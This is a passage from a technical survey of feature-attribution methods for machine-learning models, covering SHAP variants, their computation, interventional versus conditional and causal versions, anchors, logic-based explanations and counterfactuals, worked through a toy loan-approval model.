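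All these methods start from scratch for every prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all its SHAP values in one pass. The training minimises KernelSHAP's regression error over many inputs and coalitions, which doesn't require computing the true SHAP values first. If the network's outputs don't add up to the right total, FastSHAP spreads the difference equally over the features. On data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Because the network has to be trained first, FastSHAP suits users with many predictions to explain. But a user who doubts one explanation can't improve it by drawing more samples, as they could with KernelSHAP.

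Averaging a fitted model's SHAP values over a population can give a biased measure of how features relate to a real outcome, because the model only approximates that relationship. Whitehouse and colleagues present a method that corrects this bias and provides confidence intervals.

### Why trees allow exact values

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose that we compare an applicant with one row of the background data, by taking some features from the applicant and the rest from that row. This mixture reaches a particular leaf only if certain features come from the applicant and certain others from the row. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, turn this into a formula. If a leaf has output w and requires a features from the applicant and b from the background row, then

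each of the a features gets w / (a × C(a + b, a))
each of the b features gets −w / (b × C(a + b, b))

The loan model can be written as a tree with one leaf for each of its four scores. We compare the approved applicant with a low-income renter. The leaf for 1.0 is reached when both features come from the applicant, and it adds 0.5 to each feature's value. The leaf for 0.5 is reached with the applicant's income and the renter's housing, so it adds 0.25 to income and −0.25 to home. The leaf for 0.3 adds −0.15 to income and 0.15 to home, and the leaf for 0.2 adds −0.1 to each. The totals are 0.5 for income and 0.3 for home. The calculation visits each leaf once, without listing the coalitions. By linearity, the values for a collection of trees are the sums of the values for each tree.

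Lundberg and colleagues had already found a fast method, TreeSHAP, which tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves, a maximum depth of D and M features, its running time grows as TLD² instead of TL2ᴹ. They used it to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the D² factor to D.

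The original TreeSHAP needs no background rows. When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Lundberg and colleagues presented the results as exact conditional SHAP values, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) point out in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that this path-dependent version can also give different explanations for equivalent trees.

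For example, someone could rewrite the loan model as a tree that tests the postcode first and then tests income and home in both branches, without changing any applicant's score. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would credit the approved applicant's postcode with 0.14, because the first split nearly determines income in the training data. For a tree that tests only income and home, it would give the postcode 0. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, path-dependent TreeSHAP is still the most widely used version of SHAP for trees because it is so fast.

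Their own method is faster still. Suppose that each of the other features is known with probability p. The loan applicant's income then adds 0.25(1 − p) + 0.35p on average, and averaging this over all p between 0 and 1 gives 0.30. For a tree, the corresponding formula is a polynomial in p, and its values at eight well-chosen points give the average as precisely as the computer's standard arithmetic allows. On 12 benchmark models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, have merged it into their code.

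Computing SHAP values against explicit background data has also become much faster. Nadel and Wettenstein computed them for 3 million rows with 127 features, using 5 million background rows, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

### Where exact calculation becomes infeasible

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, for independent features, SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's average output can. Both take polynomial time for trees and linear regression. In linear regression, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, both are #P-hard. This means they are at least as hard as counting the solutions to difficult combinatorial puzzles, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

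The result for logistic regression is surprising because the model is so simple. It applies to the model's predicted probability, but if the output is expressed as the logarithm of the odds, the SHAP values are easy to compute, because that output is a weighted sum of the features.

The difficulty of the calculation also depends on the version of SHAP. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) studied the case where a dataset supplies the distribution of the features. For a single decision tree, interventional SHAP then takes polynomial time, but conditional SHAP is NP-hard. For a collection of trees, interventional SHAP is easy if the model sums the trees' numerical outputs, but hard if each tree votes for a class. For the neural networks they studied, the calculation is hard even with a single background row.

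These results concern exact values in the worst case. Sampling avoids them by accepting some error, but Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value is NP-hard.

### What the axioms leave open

Someone must choose the coalition function before the axioms can determine how to divide the output. The choice of background data alone can change an explanation completely. The next table gives four explanations of the approved applicant's score, each based on a comparison with one of the four kinds of applicant.

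| Compared with | Their score | Income's share | Home's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income renter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Low-income homeowner | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| High-income renter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High-income homeowner | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. SHAP attributes the whole difference in prediction to income when it compares this applicant with low-income homeowners, and to home ownership when it compares the applicant with high-income renters. The usual SHAP values are the averages in the last row. The top row also matches LIME's coefficients when LIME weights all its samples equally, since both then measure the effect of switching features from 0 to 1.

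The choice of output also affects the result. Suppose we explain the decision instead of the score, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average is 0.25, because the bank approves a quarter of applicants. Knowing either income or home ownership alone raises it to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each feature gets 0.375. Income therefore contributes more than home ownership to the score, but the two contribute equally to the decision. Sarpong and Commey stress that the uniqueness theorem assumes a fixed coalition function and does not determine which one to use. The person asking for the explanation therefore has to choose the output and the comparison.

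### Interactions between features

A single number per feature also hides how features work together. Income's 0.30 is an average of 0.25 and 0.35, and nothing in it reveals that income matters more to homeowners. Lundberg and colleagues' reply is to report interactions separately, with an index that game theorists had already developed. For two features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

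v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between features i and j is the amount by which knowing j changes what i adds to the prediction. The Shapley interaction index averages this amount over coalitions of the other features, and SHAP interaction values assign half of the result to each of the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values.

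For the loan applicant, the interaction between income and home is 1.0 − 0.75 − 0.65 + 0.5 = 0.10. Subtracting half of this, 0.05, from each SHAP value leaves main effects of 0.25 for income and 0.15 for home. The two main effects and the interaction still add up to 0.5. The interaction is smaller than the 0.4 in the bank's formula because it measures departures from the average applicant. If the low-income renter were the only baseline, it would be 0.4.

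Even the sign depends on this comparison. The bank's formula rewards the combination of income and ownership, but for a homeowner with a low income, the same calculation gives 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.65 + 0.5 = −0.10. The result is negative because owning a home adds less for this applicant than on average.

Interactions also make explanations longer. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Wettenstein and colleagues made pairwise interactions for trees 3.8 to 58 times faster to compute, and interactions among some larger groups up to 1,200 times faster. But someone still has to read the results, and a complete list of interactions can be as complicated as the model.

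## What does a SHAP value mean when features are correlated?

SHAP fills in values for the features that are not yet known. The interventional version draws these values without regard to the known features, while the conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey write that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Both versions give the same result when the features are independent, but when they are correlated, one version can assign importance to a feature to which the other assigns none.

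Interventional and conditional SHAP values differ because the first measures how the output changes, on average, when someone sets one feature and leaves the others alone, while the second measures how much our best guess of the output changes when we learn that feature's value.

### The loan applicant's postcode

Interventional SHAP gave the approved applicant 0.30 for income, 0.20 for home ownership and 0 for the postcode. In conditional SHAP the postcode counts because it reveals income. Anyone who learns that the applicant lives in the first district can infer a high income, and should then expect a score of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Learning the income as well adds nothing. With three features there are six orders of arrival:

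| Order of arrival | Income adds | Home adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, postcode, home | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Income, home, postcode | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Postcode, income, home | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Postcode, home, income | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Home, income, postcode | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Home, postcode, income | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.142 |

Income and postcode carry the same information, so whichever is added first gets all the credit. On average, each gets half, even though the formula doesn't use the postcode.

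Now suppose the bank rewrote its formula to use the postcode in place of income. Every real applicant would keep the same score, so conditional SHAP would give the same three numbers. Conditional SHAP can't reveal which of the two features the formula uses, because it depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that actually occur. Interventional SHAP would move the whole 0.30 from income to the postcode.

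### The argument for setting inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version from three premises: the explanation is about the algorithm's output rather than an outcome in the world, the algorithm's inputs cause that output, and setting some inputs doesn't change the others. The missing features should therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution, which makes the expected output after setting the known features the same average that interventional SHAP uses. They conclude that the quantity Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation was the right one, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately are making it worse.

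Their simplest example is a model that returns the first of two yes-or-no features, where the second always equals the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional SHAP gives half of that, 0.25, to the second feature, even though the model doesn't use it. A similar example in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows that an imperfect copy also gets credit. If the two features agree 90% of the time, the unused one still gets 0.20.

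This only appears to breach the null player axiom, which gives zero to any feature that adds nothing. The axiom applies to the coalition function, and learning the copy changes the expected output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) generalises the point: the axioms hold for the coalition function, but users want guarantees about the model. One of its examples is the model 100x + y, with three equally common inputs: x and y both 1, only x equal to 1, and only y equal to 1. Raising y always raises the output. Yet for an input with x = 1, conditional SHAP gives y a credit of about −7.9 when y is 1 and +16.1 when y is 0. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that x is 1 and raises the expected output. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude from these credits that the model penalises y.

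Sundararajan and Najmi found a related problem in real data when they fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. The method also works poorly when values seldom repeat. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single feature identifies the patient and therefore determines the prediction. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives the ten features equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating similar patients as matches avoids the problem, but the explanations then depend on how similar patients must be to match, and it is unclear how to set that threshold.

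Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, compares the input with a baseline, which is one other input that the user picks. They proved that it is the only method satisfying a list of axioms about the model itself. One axiom gives zero to any feature the model doesn't use, and another rules out reversals like the one in 100x + y. Interventional SHAP, which averages over many baselines, keeps these two properties. Sundararajan and Najmi see some benefit in letting the user choose the baseline. For example, a refused applicant could be compared with someone of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

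Janzing and colleagues also tested interventional and conditional SHAP on linear models, taking a feature's correct share to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional SHAP came closer to this share, both in simulations and on smartphone sensor data. However, for a linear model this formula gives the interventional SHAP value, so the test shows how far conditional SHAP departs from interventional SHAP but can't show which is right.

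### Running the model on impossible inputs

Interventional SHAP evaluates the model partly on inputs that never occur. For the loan applicant, these include high earners in the second district. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the inputs are logically impossible. A model has three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. To compute the output when only the first two are known, interventional SHAP combines them with the third feature's value from another row, which is almost never their product. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them affect the explanation.

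The loan formula gives sensible scores for impossible applicants, so the problem doesn't show. Suppose the bank's software returned 0 whenever income and postcode disagreed, to catch mistyped forms. No real applicant's score would change, but interventional SHAP would now give the approved applicant 0.1625 for income, 0.175 for home and 0.1625 for the postcode.

Janzing and colleagues could fairly say that this explanation is faithful to the new program, because changing the postcode alone would now cut the score to 0, so the postcode is a cause of the output. But much of the explanation describes an error check that no real applicant has triggered. In a neural network, nobody has decided what should happen on such inputs, and two networks that agree on all real cases may differ widely on them.

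The gap also allows deception. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair. Kumar and colleagues conclude that changing some features of a case before running the model is "inherently misleading". That seems too strong if the goal is to learn what function the model computes, but it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to know how a model treats real people.

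### The argument for conditioning

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs if the conditional distributions can be estimated well. Its supporters also see an advantage in giving credit to features the model doesn't use. For example, lenders have used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, a practice called redlining, and an audit that checks only which inputs the model uses would miss this. Kumar and colleagues trace the idea to Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature can have indirect influence through other features that reveal it.

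*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, conditional SHAP gave it credit and reduced the credit for the others. The same calculation could expose a model's reliance on stand-ins for a protected characteristic, although they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could do so too.

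One problem with conditional SHAP is that its values depend on which features are on the list. If we leave the postcode off the loan applicant's list, conditional SHAP gives income 0.30 and home 0.20, the same as interventional SHAP. Adding the postcode raises home's share to 0.217, even though home ownership is unrelated to postcode in this example, because home now comes after the income information in four orders out of six instead of one out of two. Income and postcode together get 0.283, less than income had alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens in general with duplicated features, and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers. A conditional explanation of d features also requires 2ᵈ conditional distributions, which analysts have to estimate with further models.

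Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 and take it as one reason to doubt that Shapley values are a good general measure of feature importance.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues reply that interventional SHAP is "true to the model", conditional SHAP is "true to the data", and each is right for a different purpose.

For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This is expected because interventional SHAP measures the effect of changing inputs one at a time, and in a linear model it ranks the most effective change first. Still, that effect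 is what an applicant wants to know when asking which entries on the form drove the score.

For the second purpose they took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because it also credited genes that had no weight in the model. But interventional SHAP did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

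So the case for interventional SHAP as an account of the model is strong, and scientists who want to spread credit over related genes have an easier way to do it. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates a feature's direct effect through the model from the effect of its dependence on other features, so that both can be reported. The postcode's 0.142 would then be entirely a dependence effect.

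An explanation that is true to the data in this sense reflects associations in the data, which may not be causal. Neither version of SHAP can show whether moving to the first district would raise an applicant's income, or whether raising the activity of a gene would change the response to a drug. Several researchers have therefore tried to build causal knowledge into the calculation.

### Adding a causal graph

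Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. The method needs only part of a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It uses the conditional coalition function but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A feature's value is then what it adds to the information already available from its causes. This gives up the symmetry axiom, since features with the same information may no longer get equal credit.

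*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps every feature order but changes the coalition function. Fixing a feature now means intervening on it in the world, which also changes any missing features that are its effects. Janzing and colleagues also use the term "intervening", but they mean changing one of the model's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged.

For the loan applicant, the results depend on why high earners live in the first district:

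| Link between income and postcode | Method | Income | Home | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income determines postcode | Asymmetric | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0 |
| Income determines postcode | Causal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Postcode determines income | Asymmetric | 0 | 0.217 | 0.283 |
| Postcode determines income | Causal | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.142 |
| A third factor determines both | Asymmetric | 0.142 | 0.217 | 0.142 |
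| A third factor determines both | Causal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Only the assumption about the world changes between rows; the bank's formula and the applicants' data stay the same. We can't determine from these data which assumption is correct. If the postcode determines income, the asymmetric method assigns zero to income, the feature the formula actually uses. The first row also contradicts Kumar and colleagues' claim that a redundant effect leaves the other features' asymmetric values unchanged. With equal weight on each permitted order, adding the postcode changes home's value from 0.20 to 0.217.

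do-SHAP, due to Jung and colleagues, also credits features with the effects of interventions, but it requires a full causal graph. It can explain a model's output or the real outcome. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate it with salaries. Education affects an employee's seniority, and age affects education. When education is the only known feature, interventional SHAP ignores its effect on seniority. Conditional SHAP shifts the employee's likely age as well, although nobody gets older by being granted a degree. do-SHAP lets seniority respond and leaves age alone.

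The original method needed a separate formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and simulate every intervention in it. They tested this 30 times on an artificial system where they could compute the true values. Models that matched the data more closely also gave better do-SHAP estimates, and a simple linear model did poorly. They also found a way to skip coalitions that must give the same result as smaller ones. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, this cut the time for one explanation from 26 minutes to 21.

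These tests used the correct causal graph, so they don't show how well do-SHAP works with a wrong one. Parafita and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to errors in the graph. They also assume that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. The loan data violate this assumption because income and postcode never differ. A causal graph therefore doesn't remove the problem of inputs outside the data.

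### Learning the graph, and what the answers are about

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from the data by testing which variables are independent given others. Their method assumes no hidden variable affects the data. It estimates each feature's total causal effect on the real outcome, multiplies the feature's contributions by its share of these effects, and rescales the results so that they add up to the right total.

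In one artificial dataset, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. The total squared error for smoking and stress, which the paper labels a root mean squared error, was 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best method. But the "true" values used to calculate this error came from applying SHAP to a reduced set of features without coffee. Causal SHAP also gives coffee 0 because the graph has no path from coffee to cancer, so coffee would get 0 even if the model relied on it heavily.

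On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model's input in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the next-best method 0.8589, where 1 is perfect. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences don't show that Causal SHAP is better.

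*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses a different error, in which conditioning on a shared effect creates an association between unrelated causes. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, but one breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes. A glucose reading of 130 means a 93% chance of diabetes if carbohydrate intake was 35, but only 0.5% if it was 85, because the larger breakfast is enough to account for the reading. Conditional SHAP therefore gives a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes.

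Their remedy is to observe the feature of interest but set the other known features by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose to 130 gives no information about what caused it, so breakfast gets zero credit. Causal Shapley values still give breakfast negative credit in this example. do-SHAP, applied to the disease itself, gives no credit to glucose either, because changing someone's glucose reading doesn't change whether they have diabetes.

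In 3,000 random linear systems, Martin and Haufe compared one feature's importance before and after taking a second feature into account. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, conditioning on it often changed the result substantially, while intervening on it did not. In a more complex artificial diabetes example, conditional SHAP gave high body mass index negative credit, although it raises the risk, while cc-Shapley gave it positive credit. With real protein measurements, cc-Shapley moved the values for one protein closer to that protein's association with the target on its own, but there was no independent measure of the correct values. The method needs a causal graph. It also has to fit two models for every feature and every set of other features, so it is practical only for small problems.

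A good diabetes model should still lower its estimate after a big breakfast, to correct for the meal's effect on glucose. Breakfast then affects the model's output even though it doesn't cause diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of zero is correct for the disease but would be wrong as a description of the model. Interventional SHAP correctly assigns breakfast a negative contribution to the model's output.

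## Which feature values fix a prediction, and which changes would reverse it?

An attribution divides an output among the features, but it doesn't show a refused applicant whether a higher income alone would have been enough. Some methods answer such questions by searching for feature values that fix the prediction whatever the other features are, or for changes that would reverse it.

### Anchors

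An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the input being explained and matches the model's prediction on nearly every other input it covers. For a model that judges whether a sentence is positive, the rule might be "if the words 'not' and 'bad' are present, the prediction is positive". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed such rules in *Anchors* because readers of a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to. Someone who sees that "not" pushed the prediction for "This movie is not bad" towards positive may wrongly expect it to do the same in a sentence containing "not good".

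A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original prediction. Its coverage is the share of all inputs to which it applies. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95, and the best anchor is the one with the largest coverage. For tables, the method keeps the feature values named in the rule and takes the rest from a random row of data. The approved loan applicant then gives these results:

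| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| postcode = 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| income = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| home = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| home = 1 and postcode = 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| income = 1 and home = 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Only the last rule is an anchor. The rule with home and postcode fails because the random row often supplies a low income. If the method used only real applicants who satisfy that rule, the rule's precision would also be 1. Anchors, like SHAP values, therefore depend on the choice of background data.

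The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by running the model, and uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to reduce the number of runs. The algorithm repeatedly tests the candidate with the best estimate and another that could still turn out to be better, and stops when the possible gap between them is small. Because an early mistake could spoil the rule, the method keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It also discards any candidate with less coverage than the best anchor found so far, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

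Anchors can expose odd behaviour. For one photograph, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog" from a system that answers questions about images. The system gave that answer to nearly any question containing the word, including "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what models would do on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After seeing one explanation of a model that predicts income, students with an anchor were right in all the predictions they made, compared with 68% for students with a LIME explanation. But the anchor group made predictions for only 43% of the cases, compared with 89% for the LIME group. The LIME group got more cases right overall, about 61% compared with 43%, but also made many confident errors. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate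 in the predictions they made on this model, at 87% and 90%, but on a model that predicts rearrest, the anchor group was right 96% of the time and the LIME group 73%. The main benefit of anchors seems to be that people know when an explanation doesn't apply.

Near a decision boundary, anchors need many conditions and apply to few cases. For a man whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor had nine conditions. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same new case, because each allows some exceptions.

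### Replacing high probability with a guarantee

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes two kinds of logic-based explanation, neither of which allows exceptions. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse the prediction while the other features stay fixed. Each set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it has the same property.

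| Applicant | Decision | Values that fix it | Changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income renter (0.2) | refuse | income alone, or home alone | income and home together |
| Low-income homeowner (0.3) | refuse | income | income |
| High-income renter (0.5) | refuse | home | home |
| High-income homeowner (1.0) | approve | income and home together | income alone, or home alone |

The last two columns determine each other. Every set of features that fixes a decision must include at least one feature from every set that could reverse it, or the reversal would still be possible. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets with this property. Likewise, the minimal sets that could reverse the decision are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

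A program can find one abductive explanation by fixing every feature and then releasing them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any input that agrees with the fixed values gets a different prediction. If so, it fixes the feature again. For the approved applicant, it can release the postcode but has to keep income and home fixed.

The hard part is checking that the fixed values guarantee the prediction. For a decision tree, the program only has to look for a leaf that is consistent with those values but has a different output. For a large neural network, it must prove that none of the vast number of possible inputs with those values gets a different output. According to Létoffé and colleagues, fast algorithms exist for several families of classifiers, but finding even one explanation is computationally hard for others. That doesn't rule out practical use. *Trustworthy Machine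 Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that leading solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

A version that needs less computation checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and its guarantee covers only that sample. If it checked only the bank's real applicants, home and postcode would wrongly count as an abductive explanation, for the same reason they could pass as an anchor. Checking every possible input avoids this error but treats inputs that never occur as equal to real ones. If the bank's software had the error check for mismatched income and postcode, the approved applicant's explanation would have to include the postcode too.

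### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva use these definitions to argue that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order. Their simplest example, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), is a regression tree with two yes-or-no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both features of the input to be explained equal 1. Feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, so changing only feature 2 would make no difference. Changing feature 1 would raise the output to 1.5.

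All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent, and interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
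| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 gets zero because it raises the expected output when it comes first and lowers it by the same amount when it comes second. Comparing with a single baseline doesn't solve the problem. A similar model returns 1 if feature 1 is on and twice feature 2 otherwise. When the baseline has both features off, Baseline Shapley gives feature 1 zero and feature 2 the whole difference of 1 in the output.

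Such cases also occur outside tiny trees. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there is a yes-or-no function for which the feature with the largest SHAP value is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no abductive explanation of the prediction. The 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues adds examples in which the output varies continuously with the inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees, treating all inputs as equally likely. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in a medical tree and for 82 of 486 (16.8%) in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe.

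Huang and Marques-Silva considered the natural objection that SHAP measures a feature's average contribution rather than whether the feature is enough to fix the prediction. They answered that they could see no meaning for such scores that would not mislead people who use them to make decisions.

One of the critics' own medical cases suggests that an irrelevant feature's SHAP value can still be meaningful. The tree predicts the disease for a patient who has no petechiae (small spots on the skin). The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, because the prediction would be the same if the patient had them. Yet its SHAP value is −0.14, larger in size than the 0.04 for the patient's place of residence, which is relevant. In this tree, petechiae can be enough on their own to fix a prediction of disease, so learning that a patient has none makes that prediction less likely. The negative value correctly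 reflects this, although the patient's other features then fix the prediction as disease. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects appeals to the sign of a SHAP value because an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction. That is true of the single prediction, but a SHAP value also depends on the model's output for other inputs.

The loan model shows the same difference. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, home ownership gets a SHAP value of +0.125 for the refused homeowner on a low income, because homeowners are approved more often on average. But the low income alone fixes this refusal, and changing home ownership would not reverse it.

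The critics' objections are consistent with Shapley's mathematics, because the null player axiom doesn't work in reverse. A feature with a value of zero may still add something to some coalitions. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that a feature that influences a decision can get a low or zero value because its contributions cancel. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of a function that includes the cosine of a feature. The feature's SHAP value is zero wherever the cosine is zero, although the function depends on the feature.

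The criticism does hold against a common reading of SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced the approach, took a value of zero to mean no contribution, and many users would too. In the two-feature tree, feature 1 is a cause of the output at this input and feature 2 is not, so anyone who reads SHAP values as a ranking of causes gets the order backwards. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) conclude more generally in *Null importance* that methods that define an irrelevant feature differently measure different things, and that researchers should not benchmark them against each other as if they measured the same thing.

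### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but change the coalition function, which now assigns a set of features 1 if their values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature tree, any set containing feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 alone gets 0, so the corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. They proved that under this definition a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

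For numerical outputs, the scores depend on which outputs count as equal. The scores of 1 and 0 require exact equality, which the 2026 paper uses. The 2024 paper states a tolerance of 0.5, which, if applied literally, would make 1.5 count as equal to 1. Either feature alone would then fix the output, and each would score 0.5.

Corrected scores also don't always show whether a prediction requires two features together or just one of them. The approved loan applicant gets 0.5 for income and 0.5 for home because approval requires both. The low-income renter gets the same scores, although either feature is enough for that refusal. The scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, or by how much. When there are few abductive explanations, listing them is more informative than giving the scores.

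No fast method computes the corrected scores exactly, so the tool nuSHAP estimates them by sampling orders in which features arrive. For complex models, it also checks the guarantee on only a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with those of the SHAP software, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of flowers but about 0 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The two tools therefore often disagree in practice, but these figures don't show that nuSHAP's rankings are more useful.

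### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, and a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values, as in "you would have got the loan if your income had been high". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly with European data protection law in mind. These explanations don't require the recipient to understand the model or the company to publish it.

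They find the changed input x′ by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The first term favours outputs near y′ and the second keeps the change small. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance divides the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. Without this scaling, a change of one dollar in salary would count the same as a change of one year in age. Using absolute changes also tends to favour altering a few features over altering many slightly.

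For the loan model, we can measure distance by counting the features that change, so the nearest counterfactuals make the same changes as the contrastive explanations. The homeowner who scores 0.3 needs only a high income, and the renter who scores 0.2 needs both a high income and a home.

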